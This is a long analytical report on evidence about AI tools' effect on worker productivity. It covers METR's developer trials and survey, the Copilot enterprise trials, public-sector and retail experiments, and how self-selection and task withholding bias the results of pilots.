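The outside experts in METR's trial had done none of the work, so they had felt no relief at being helped and had no waiting or checking to forget. They were also free to predict a slowdown. They still overestimated the benefit by more than the developers did. A general belief that AI saves time was evidently enough to mislead them, and it may also explain much of the developers' error, since their final estimate was so close to their first. Workers' expectations and their inability to see how long a task would have taken without AI could together produce most of the gap. Effort may add to it, but the evidence for that is weaker.

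### Perceived and measured results in the wider literature

If people generally overestimate how much AI helps them, studies that rely on opinion should have more favorable results than studies that rely on measurement. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, from the number of lines of code to how satisfied developers felt. A typical paper used about five. The studies had too few measures in common for the reviewers to combine effect sizes, so they classified each result by its direction. The table covers the 27 papers that set out to study productivity.

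| Direction of result | Perceived (90 results) | Objective (77 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71% | 55% |
| Neutral | 17% | 30% |
| Negative | 7% | 14% |
| Mixed | 6% | 1% |

Wittig and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because some papers contributed several results, which are not independent. The perceived and objective results also come largely from different studies, with different tools and tasks, so misjudgement may not explain all of the difference. A majority of the objective results were positive too. The table is consistent with a moderate bias in people's opinions, but it does not support the idea that people are usually wrong about the direction of the effect.

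*Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, shows a larger gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest gains, which come from users and vendors, and the lowest, which come from independent measurement. Comparing only the highest and lowest figures exaggerates the usual difference, though, and here too the figures describe different tools and kinds of work.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

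By 2026, people were claiming far more than a 20% saving. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, the median respondent reported a smaller increase, to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Value rises less than speed if people spend the saved time on less important tasks.

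METR asked about value in three ways. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR had designed the months question and a third question, about the fraction of value, to produce roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. An employer that asks only one such question will not see how much the wording affects the answer.

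METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates closer to the truth. Other possible explanations are that they lowered them too far, had work that suited AI less well, or had less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helped most. If they did lower their estimates because of the trial, a worker's estimate depends partly on what that worker has read about other people's estimates.

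The respondents were not typical of technical workers. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email took part, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

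Most respondents gave reasonably consistent answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Looking back a year later, the median respondent put the value gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. At that time, METR's developers were taking longer with AI while believing it saved them time. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so some of them may well have gained, but their recollections can't replace a measurement.

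### One small study with old tools

METR's results may not generalize because the trial had 16 participants, all experts on their own projects, and most of its tasks date from February and March 2025. AI slowed those developers down then, but it might speed them up now.

The small sample makes the size of the gap uncertain. If AI slowed developers by only 2%, the favourable end of the interval, those who believed it had saved them 20% were wrong by 22 percentage points. At the other end, they were wrong by 59. It is therefore fairly clear that this group overestimated the savings, but an employer cannot correct its own survey by subtracting the commonly quoted gap of about 40 points. The 2023 Copilot trial is a further reason to avoid this correction, because people in that trial underestimated their gain.

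A stronger objection is that the tools in METR's 2025 study are now old. Better AI could have turned the slowdown into a real saving, which would bring the measured result closer to what people believed. But workers still wouldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Their estimates could even get worse in one respect, because someone who hands a whole task to an agent sees less of the work than someone who accepts suggestions line by line. People's beliefs about the time saved have also risen as the tools have improved, so nobody can tell from the 2025 result whether a worker who now reports a threefold speedup is overestimating it by a little or a lot.

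A newer study with both kinds of evidence would settle this, but such studies are hard to find. When METR published its 2026 survey, it knew of only one study that had collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure, which was its own early-2025 trial. METR did not count another trial it had run in late 2025. The 2023 Copilot trial collected estimates and times from the same people, but only for one assigned exercise. Yu and colleagues collected forecasts and times from largely separate groups and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

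*Evolving with AI* (2026) combines a survey with records from developers' code editors. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had increased their productivity. In the records, both AI users and non-users typed more over time, though at different rates. Typing more does not necessarily mean finishing sooner, so the records cannot confirm or refute what the respondents believed.

Workers' estimates may still be useful for deciding which tasks to measure first. METR's developers were wrong about the average effect of AI, but the more time they expected it to save on a task, the less it slowed them down. On tasks where they expected to save a third or more of their time, AI did not slow them down.

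## What controlled trials found, and why their results differ

Controlled trials do not depend on workers' guesses, but their results still vary widely. Freelance programmers in one trial finished in less than half the time with AI, while the experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial took 19% longer. Most of the best-known trials tested tools from before 2025, so their percentages are out of date. The trials are still useful for working out why a tool helps in one pilot and fails in another.

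### Coding assistants

The most quoted figure, that AI makes programmers 55% faster, comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. They randomly gave 45 of them access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. The other 50 could still search the web. Everyone earned more for finishing sooner, from $20 to $160, and the researchers timed each programmer until the code first passed all twelve tests.

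The task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). These averages leave out about a quarter of the participants, because they cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. The task also suited Copilot because it was short, did not require fitting code into an existing program, and involved a small web server, which is common in the public code Copilot was trained on. The researchers did not study code quality beyond the tests, and three of the four worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

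Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied the same assistant, Copilot, in ordinary jobs at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The firms ran these trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, so they were real enterprise pilots. Developers or teams were randomly chosen to get access first, and the researchers counted each developer's weekly pull requests.

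| Trial | Dates | Developers | Change for those who used Copilot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | May to June 2022 | 95 | 56% less time on one task | 21% to 89% less |
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | 27% more pull requests | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | 18% more pull requests | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | 54% more pull requests | 30% fewer to 138% more |
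| Three firms combined | 2022 to 2023 | 4,867 after exclusions | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |

The combined figure weights each firm's estimate by one over its squared standard error. Microsoft therefore gets 64% of the weight, while the manufacturer gets only 6% despite having the most developers. Everyone at the manufacturer had access within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers who had Copilot with those still waiting for it. Even at Microsoft, a 27% rise meant only about one more pull request per developer per month.

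Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. The trial's incomplete data give an estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including these data would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

The 26% figure is for developers who took up Copilot, and many did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. The average effect of offering Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture, counting people who ignored it, was a 4.7% rise in pull requests, with an interval from 2% fewer to 12% more. This figure is more relevant to a firm buying licences for everyone, just as the six-minute average was for the briefing-note department.

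To estimate the effect on users, Cui and colleagues in essence divide the effect of the offer by the extra share of people who used the tool because of it. In Microsoft's first 29 weeks, the offer raised output by 3.9% and raised average use by about 18 percentage points:

3.9% ÷ 0.18 ≈ 22%

The 27% estimate in the table is higher partly because it gives more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups. It assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it. Take-up at Microsoft later reached about three-quarters, so the 4.7% probably understates the effect the same offer would have had once people were familiar with the tool.

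The freelancers' 56% and the firms' 26% are also in different units. Someone who needs 56% less time per task can finish 2.3 times as many tasks in an hour, so the gap between the trials is wider than it looks. The rest of a developer's job could account for much of it. If coding makes up a share c of the work behind each pull request, and AI cuts coding time by a share s, the number of pull requests rises by:

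1 ÷ (1 − s × c) − 1

With s at 0.56, a 26% rise requires c to be about 0.37, or three hours of an eight-hour day. The trials did not measure c, so the calculation shows only that the two results need not conflict.

Other company trials fall between these extremes. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a large company, found that developers were about 21% faster with AI. In a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, Copilot users finished tasks 42% faster than the control group, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025).

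### Writing, data analysis and customer support

Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment gave university-educated workers writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, short reports and emails. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and their work scored 18% higher for quality. In a later experiment with management consultants, AI users did much better than the control group at inventing and pitching new products, but worse on a business problem that required them to combine figures with interviews.

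*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) summarises both experiments and reports a new one with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates financial firms. Staff chose either a document task or a data task and did a first exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly selected who could use an application built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The document group answered twelve questions about an insurer's report, and the data group analysed a large insurance dataset. The graders did not know who had used AI.

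| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document answers, score out of 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Document task, minutes | 33 | 50 |
| Data answers, score out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Data task, minutes | 33.5 | 32.5 |

On documents, AI users scored 17% higher and took 34% less time. On data, they scored 12% lower and saved no time. Adjusting for people's backgrounds and first exercises reduced the document gain to 12% (with an interval from almost zero to 24%) and the data loss to 11% (3% to 18%). If the bank had tested only documents, it might have bought the tool for its analysts too.

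Both results partly reflect the tasks and who did them. Two of the document questions could be answered with a bare yes or no, which scored 0 or 1 out of 4. The control group gave such answers to these questions a quarter to a third of the time, while the AI usually wrote more. If each bare answer lowered the score by two points, these questions would explain about a quarter of the quality gap. People with data skills had chosen the data task, so most participants were already good at it. The control group scored 91%, so AI could raise scores only slightly but could lower them a lot. The control group also had ready-made pivot tables, which summarise a spreadsheet automatically.

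*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of customer support, covers 5,172 human support agents at a firm that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. The firm did not randomly choose who got it first, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial of the same size. The evidence is also very old by AI standards. The tool ran on a version of GPT-3, and the data begin in autumn 2020, according to *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study.

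### Seven uses at one online retailer

Firms differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why studies from different firms get different results. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by reporting seven randomised trials at one international online retailer, all run between September 2023 and June 2024. The trials measured outcomes for customers and sales rather than how quickly staff worked.

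| Use of AI | What the control group had | Result with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 16.3% more sales | 5% to 28% more |
| Rewriting search queries | Basic translation | 2.9% more sales | 0.1% to 6% more |
| Product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | 2.1% more sales | 0.4% to 4% more |
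| Marketing messages to phones | Messages written by staff | 1.6% more sales | 5% less to 8% more |
| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | 4.5% less sales | 12% less to 3% more |
| Contesting disputed card payments | Outsourced workers | 15% higher success rate | Not reported |
| Translating live chat | Agents without AI translation | 5.2% higher satisfaction | Not reported |

The same technical team built all seven systems, so Fang and colleagues doubt that implementation quality explains the spread in results. They attribute it mainly to what the AI replaced. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with a message telling customers that nobody could help them. In a separate comparison, it performed about as well as human agents. Customers who had the chatbot, with a human to take over when needed, spent 11.5% more than those who had only a human, though the evidence for this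 gain was weaker. A pilot report that says "the chatbot raised sales by 16%" without describing the control group leaves out what a firm with support staff most needs to know.

Nobody had adapted the model to advertising, and the titles it wrote left out words that shoppers search for. Only about 40% of the customers assigned to AI marketing messages received one, which diluted any effect. Two of the researchers consulted for the retailer, and a third worked there.

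### Type of task and familiarity with the material

Results also vary widely between tasks inside one company. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. In November, the rate was an estimated 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A pilot confined to one of these tasks would give a misleading picture of the other. Without a control group, these success rates do not show how much time the agents saved. Someone still has to find and repair the failures, and the computing can be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for OpenAI's heaviest users.

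Tasks grouped under a broad label such as "document work" can differ in similar ways. At the Irish central bank, AI users did well on questions whose answers lay in one part of the report and poorly on those that required information from throughout it. A department that mostly looks up single facts could reasonably expect more from that tool than one that compares whole documents.

How familiar the worker and the AI are with the material also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare customer problems, where support agents had less experience but the system had seen enough examples to help. Agents presumably already knew how to solve common problems, and the system had seen too few examples of very rare ones. METR's developers, who knew their own projects far better than the AI did, were in a similar position to agents handling common problems.

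*Vibe Coding*, the review of AI-assisted programming, proposes that productivity gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. This would fit the results from the freelancers' small server and METR's large, old projects. But Microsoft's developers also seem to have gained, and they work on products built up over many years. No study in the review was designed to test the idea. The age of the code may matter less than how much of the necessary knowledge is written down where the AI can read it.

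### Junior and senior staff

Several studies found that less skilled workers gained most. In customer support, according to the summary of Brynjolfsson's study, the gain was about 30% for the least skilled agents and close to zero for the most skilled, whose work also declined slightly in quality. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

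The Microsoft trial also suggests that newer staff benefit more, but less clearly than people often claim. Among developers who adopted Copilot, pull requests rose by 39% for newer staff and 13% for longer-serving staff, but the estimates are so noisy that chance could explain the difference. The average effect of being offered Copilot differed clearly between the groups, with 15% more pull requests for newer staff and 5% fewer for longer-serving staff. Newer staff were also more likely to adopt Copilot and keep using it, so this gap may reflect differences in use as well as in how much the tool helped.

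In the Irish trial, AI helped the best staff as well as the weaker half, though it helped the weaker half more. Among staff who had done best on the first document exercise, AI users' average score fell from 2.67 to 2.28 in the main task, while the control group's fell from 2.72 to 2.05. Both scores probably fell because the main task was harder. Without a control group, the trial would have recorded only the AI users' decline, and AI would have seemed to make the best staff worse.

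Other evidence suggests that stronger workers gain more from AI. Cui and colleagues cite a study of entrepreneurs in which the most productive benefited most. In the central bank's data task, AI users with more experience of such tools scored higher than those with less. Peng and colleagues suggest that people who code for more hours a day gain more. *How much does AI impact development speed?* suggests the same, although its result could be due to chance.

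These findings conflict less once "skill" is defined precisely. A programmer can be new to a company but have twenty years of experience, and senior developers often code for fewer hours than juniors. What the AI contributes may also matter. A novice support agent gains from a suggested reply that an expert would have written anyway. An entrepreneur who asks for business advice has to judge which suggestions are good, and stronger entrepreneurs may be better at this. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a trial that gave novices and experts both kinds of work.

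### Training, novelty and learning

The trials at Microsoft and Accenture cannot show whether training made people more productive, though pilot managers often blame poor results on a lack of it. Neither firm chose at random who got training, and the firms differed in many other ways. Accenture offered an online training session and asked managers to encourage their teams, while Microsoft only sent emails. Take-up started faster at Accenture, possibly because of the training, but levelled off at just over 60%. At Microsoft, two reminder emails in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5% within two weeks, and it eventually passed Accenture's.

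Fitzpatrick and colleagues considered adding a group trained to write requests to the AI, but decided they had too few participants. Several participants later asked for such training. The freelance programmers gained 56% after watching a one-minute video, which suggests that people need little instruction to use a simple tool on a simple task.

An AI tool's measured effect can shrink or grow as people get used to it. Some changes in behaviour happen only because the tool is new, and these novelty effects fade. Shoppers might click on an unusual message once, for example, and ignore the tenth. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their result for marketing messages covers a single day. Novelty can also hide a benefit. Many of the central bank's AI users spent time exploring the tool and checking its answers, so they might have been faster on a second attempt.

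The evidence from the three firms is inconclusive on whether Copilot became more useful over time, as it should if developers learn to use it better. Cui and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted Copilot and found a gain in pull requests of 2% in the first three months and 11% after that. This comparison does not rely only on the lottery, so other changes could have affected the result. Estimates based on the lottery were about 32% in both periods, but they were too imprecise to rule out a substantial rise or fall.

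Workers can also keep what they learn from an AI tool after it is gone. In the customer-support study, the benefit persisted during outages of the assistant. This helps the employer but complicates a pilot that gives people the tool in some weeks and not others. Anything they learned would improve their work in the weeks without the tool, making it look less useful than it was.

A longer trial could separate the effects of novelty from those of learning, but control groups are hard to maintain. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too. Take-up had been low until the February reminders, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed substantially for only about two of the trial's eight months.

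### Agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns assistants, while many firms are now deciding whether to buy agents. So far, few published trials compare people using agents with a control group, and much of the available evidence comes from individual projects. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco in August and September 2025. An engineer with four AI agents built a digital signature service that the bank had planned for a team of four.

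The engineer finished in three stages of three weeks each, instead of the planned six. Reviewers found one defect after validation, and none appeared after release. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that agents multiply the output of an experienced engineer. This engineer had worked with the bank's systems for four years and could recognise when the agents were wrong.

The project shows that such a result is possible, but one success cannot show how often it would happen. The result was compared with a plan, and plans can overestimate the work required. The bank's measure of output per hour rose more than fivefold between the first stage and the last, but partly because the work shifted towards web pages, which score higher under its system. A researcher who took part in the project also extracted the data. To find out what the agents contributed, the bank would need to randomly assign similar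 projects to engineers with and without them, and include ordinary engineers as well as one who knew the systems unusually well.

### How fast a result goes out of date

The Copilot exercise with freelancers ended in June 2022, and the paper appeared eight months later. That is quick for research, but AI now changes a great deal in eight months. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this length doubles about every 3.6 months:

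8 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 2.2 doublings

2^2.2 ≈ 4.6

So when a report appears eight months after its trial ended, the newest models can handle tasks more than four times as long as the newest models could at the end of the trial. This pace seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Even at a pace 10% slower, eight months would cover two doublings. The task lengths are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

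METR's measure describes AI working alone, but employees still have to explain the task and check the result, so a fourfold increase in task length does not mean that workers save four times as much time. The control group also changes. Many office workers already have a chatbot, so a trial of a new tool could find a smaller gain even if the tool is far better than the old one.

A pilot's results can go out of date within months. In OpenAI's figures, its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23% to 46%. Better models may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Either way, a company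 with similar work that ran its pilot in March and made its decision in October would have relied on a success rate that was far too low by then.

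## How the choice of people and tasks changes the result

In those trials, the gain depended on who used the tool and what they used it for. Firms running pilots also have to choose people and tasks, and they rarely choose either at random. Some firms never run pilots. Within a firm that does, some staff volunteer, managers give licences to some of the volunteers, some licence holders stop using the tool, and some of those who remain don't answer the survey. In some trials, workers also decide which of their tasks to include. People who expect to benefit are more likely to be included at most of these stages, so a pilot's result usually describes them better than it describes the staff who would get the tool next. One recent trial had the opposite bias, because the developers who valued AI most kept some of their work out of the trial.

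### The difference that existed before the tool

Many pilot reports compare people who use the tool with people who do not. Write Y₁ for a group's average output with the tool and Y₀ for its average output without it. The difference between users and non-users then splits into two parts:

Y₁(users) − Y₀(non-users) = [Y₁(users) − Y₀(users)] + [Y₀(users) − Y₀(non-users)]

The first bracket is the tool's effect on its users, and the second is the difference that would have existed between the groups without it. The equation always holds because it subtracts the users' average without the tool and then adds it back. But that average is a counterfactual that no one observes, so the total alone is not enough to determine how much of it is due to the tool. For the fast briefing-note writers who volunteered, the tool accounted for 6 of the 18 minutes and their existing lead for the other 12.

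Real data can be just as lopsided. In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) studied the technology division of a large Norwegian public body, where about 100 developers volunteered for Copilot in September 2023. They compared the code that 25 users and 14 non-users wrote in the year before Copilot arrived and the year after.

| Lines of code added per week | Year before | Year after |
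|---|---|---|
| Copilot users | 188 | 200 |
| Non-users | 80 | 70 |
| Difference | 108 | 130 |

In the second year, Copilot users wrote nearly three times as much code as non-users, but they had already written more than twice as much before they had the tool. The gap grew from 108 lines to 130. If it would otherwise have stayed at 108, Copilot accounts for the 22-line increase, and almost half of that increase came from non-users writing less. Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the users' activity after they adopted Copilot. They could have missed a modest gain because they studied so few developers, and lines of code are a crude measure of such a gain.

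One developer did not use Copilot because their team had already designed away most of the repetitive code it is good at writing, and another had been put off by an unimpressive demonstration. The first developer would probably have gained little from a licence, so even a correct estimate of Copilot's effect on users would not have predicted its effect on that team.

Subtracting the earlier gap works only if the gap would have stayed the same. An employer might instead try to adjust for everything it knows about its staff, as the Department for Work and Pensions did in its Copilot evaluation. A trial of a workplace wellness programme shows how badly such adjustments can fail. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois to join a study, and 4,834 enrolled. The researchers then randomly selected 3,300 of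 them to have access to a programme of health screenings, classes and cash rewards.

Before the programme began, participants' annual medical spending was already $1,384 lower than non-participants'. When Jones and colleagues compared the two groups afterwards, the programme seemed to save money, similar to what earlier studies had reported. In the randomised comparison, it had no significant effect on spending, and the 99% confidence interval excluded the apparent saving. Even extensive adjustment for people's recorded characteristics did not remove the bias caused by healthier people taking part.

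The groups differed in the other direction on productivity. Participants were more likely to have taken sick leave before the programme and less likely to have worked more than 50 hours a week, so the same naive comparison could have made the programme look harmful. An employer therefore cannot assume that the bias runs in the same direction for every outcome.

### Enthusiasts and everyone else

Even with a randomly chosen control group, a trial measures the effect only on the people in it, who may differ from the rest of the staff. Suppose 20% of an organisation's staff are enthusiasts who would gain 12% from an AI assistant, and the other 80% would gain 2%. If everyone got the tool, the organisation would gain:

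0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 2% = 4%

Now suppose the pilot gives 70% of its licences to volunteers, all of them enthusiasts, and 30% to staff drawn at random, who gain 4% on average. This is roughly how the Department for Business and Trade divided its licences, though its volunteers were presumably a more mixed group. The pilot would show:

0.70 × 12% + 0.30 × 4% = 9.6%

The pilot could measure this figure perfectly and still overstate the gain from a full rollout by a factor of 2.4. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would not correct this, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around 9.6%.

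A survey can add to the error if enthusiasts are more likely to respond. In this example, they hold 76% of the licences, including those they won in the draw. If they are twice as likely as other users to return the questionnaire, they make up 86% of respondents, and the average reported gain rises to 10.6% even though everyone reports their own gain correctly. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR found that people who used AI more also reported larger gains in the value of their work. It had recruited partly through its staff's professional networks, and people in those networks were far more likely to reply than the strangers it emailed.

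The average also doesn't show who should get a licence. An employer who knew only the 9.6% figure would probably buy the tool for everyone. If the tool costs the equivalent of 3% of a worker's output, that would leave the organisation 1% better off. Buying it only for the enthusiasts would leave it 1.8% better off, because licences for the other 80% of workers cost more than they return.

Selection can also make a tool's benefit seem to fade. If enthusiasts start first and everyone else follows over a year, the average gain among users falls from 12% to 4%, even though no individual's gain has changed. Management might blame the tool or a lack of training for a drop caused only by the change in who uses it.

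### Who tries a tool and who keeps using it

An employer seldom knows in advance who will take to a tool, and staff do not really divide into two types. Microsoft has unusually good records of this from early 2026, when it offered its engineers two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, both run by typing commands in a text window. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined which eligible engineers tried Copilot CLI, and which of them then used it on at least five of their first 14 days. The table gives changes in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

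| Engineers who... | Compared with those who... | Odds of trying | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created at least two pull requests a week before the rollout | Created none | 34% higher | 31% higher |
| Had often used Copilot in their code editor | Had not used it | 83% higher | 12% to 15% lower |
| Had a manager who used Copilot CLI | Had a manager who did not | 82% higher | 22% higher |
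| Had recent users among over a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager | Had none | 216% higher | 66% higher |

The busiest engineers were more likely to start using the tool and to keep using it. A pilot that reports only on people still active at the end will therefore overrepresent them, and their high output will seem to be caused by the tool. Earlier Copilot users were keen to try the new tool but less likely to stay with it, perhaps because they already had one they liked. A firm that recruits its pilot from fans of an existing AI product could see high initial interest followed by a drop, and wrongly expect the same drop among everyone else.

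The link with colleagues' use suggests another way a pilot could underestimate a tool. If the firm scatters a few hundred licences across thousands of staff, most licence holders will rarely see anyone else using the tool. After a full rollout they would see it used often, and more of them might take it up. However, Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not tell how much of the link came from engineers influencing one another. Similar engineers tend to work together, and some may have adopted the tool independently for the same reasons.

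They also estimated that engineers who used either agent in the first week of the rollout merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), based on the output of engineers who never used the agents. To test whether the two groups were already drifting apart, they repeated the analysis with a pretend start date in October 2025 and found a change indistinguishable from zero (−1.1%). This makes a long-standing trend an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out that some engineers picked up an agent in January because they were starting a large project that month. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools.

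Even if the 24% is exactly right, it applies to people who started in the first week and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. It does not predict the gain for engineers who waited until April or who seldom write code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues discuss a study of the code editor Cursor in which an early gain across open-source projects faded within three months, and suggest that the average may have fallen partly because less committed users joined. In their own data, the gain for the first-week group was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance.

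Comparing the same engineers across different weeks avoids the differences between people. In weeks when Microsoft's engineers used an agent on three days, they merged 15% more pull requests than in weeks when they did not use one. In weeks when they used it on five or more days, they merged 50% more. But an engineer's work also varies from week to week, and an engineer might use the agent most in a week of small, routine fixes, which would have produced many pull requests anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat this result as an association.

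### The tasks developers kept out of METR's second trial

Task selection can also hide a productivity gain. In August 2025, METR began a second trial to test whether newer tools had reversed the slowdown it had measured early that year. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some with smaller and newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, developers submitted their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why it did not trust them.

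| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus sign in METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks took less time, though it is easy to misread as a slowdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes the new data as a sign that recent models materially accelerate developers. But the gain is not established, because both late-2025 intervals include no effect and the 18% comes from only ten people. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

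METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from its study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

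A lottery cannot correct for this, because it deals only with the tasks that people submit. Suppose developers withhold 30% of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI. AI would cut the time for that work by 60%, but it cuts the time for the rest by only 5%. The trial sees only the rest and finds a saving of 5%. The true saving across all the work is:

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 5% = 21.5%

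Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned this way. This distorts the comparison even among submitted tasks. For example, four tasks might take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours by hand, and an AI tool might halve each of those times. Developers with AI would finish all four, in an average of two hours. Developers without it might give up on the ten-hour task and finish the other three, also in an average of two hours, so the tool would appear to save no time. METR's first trial adjusted for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take, but this helps only with tasks that developers expected to be long.

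The measurements also had problems. Developers who started an agent and then worked on something else found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Such differences could distort the estimate in either direction.

METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than its figures. That conclusion depends on developers recognising the tasks where AI would help most, which those in METR's first trial could partly do. But those developers also overestimated the benefit in general, so the savings on the withheld tasks may be smaller than developers believed. METR has since turned to other ways of measuring the effect. Bowley doubts that a controlled experiment is still practical now that nearly every developer uses AI.

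### How large the bias could be

The tasks that developers did submit give a few clues about the missing ones. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's public dataset and found an overall time saving of 6%. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the lottery, that it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The saving also varied between developers, and the highest individual estimate was 25%.

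These differences are in the direction METR suspected, but they are much smaller than the gap in the invented example. If the saving on the withheld 30% of work had been 12% rather than 60%, the true overall saving would have been about 7%, close to the trial's 5%. The share of work withheld also matters, but METR reported only the share of *developers* who withheld some tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only about a tenth of the total would be missing. Even with a 60% saving on that tenth, the true overall saving would be 10.5%.

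TFD also tried a deliberately generous correction, which assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing. It adds 7 percentage points, the difference between 12% and 5%, to the saving on missing tasks. This alone raises the overall saving from 6% to about 9.5%. The correction then assumes that the missing developers gain as much as the best developer in the sample, and averaging the two calculations gives a saving of about 20%.

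Most of the increase therefore comes from treating half of all developers like the single person with the highest estimate. TFD uses values that favour large savings and says the 20% is not a best guess. It also tried several ways of dividing the tasks and kept one that produced a large difference. It reports no confidence intervals. The 20% is not an upper limit either, because developers may have withheld the kind of task that AI turns from 20 hours into two, in which case nothing in the remaining data would resemble it. So the reanalysis makes a modest understatement plausible but cannot rule out a large one.

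Before randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, a firm could ask developers to list all their upcoming work, including tasks they would refuse to do without AI, and estimate the hours for each. The firm still would not know how much time AI saves on the refused tasks, but it could estimate how much of the work its result leaves out.

### Early sites and later ones

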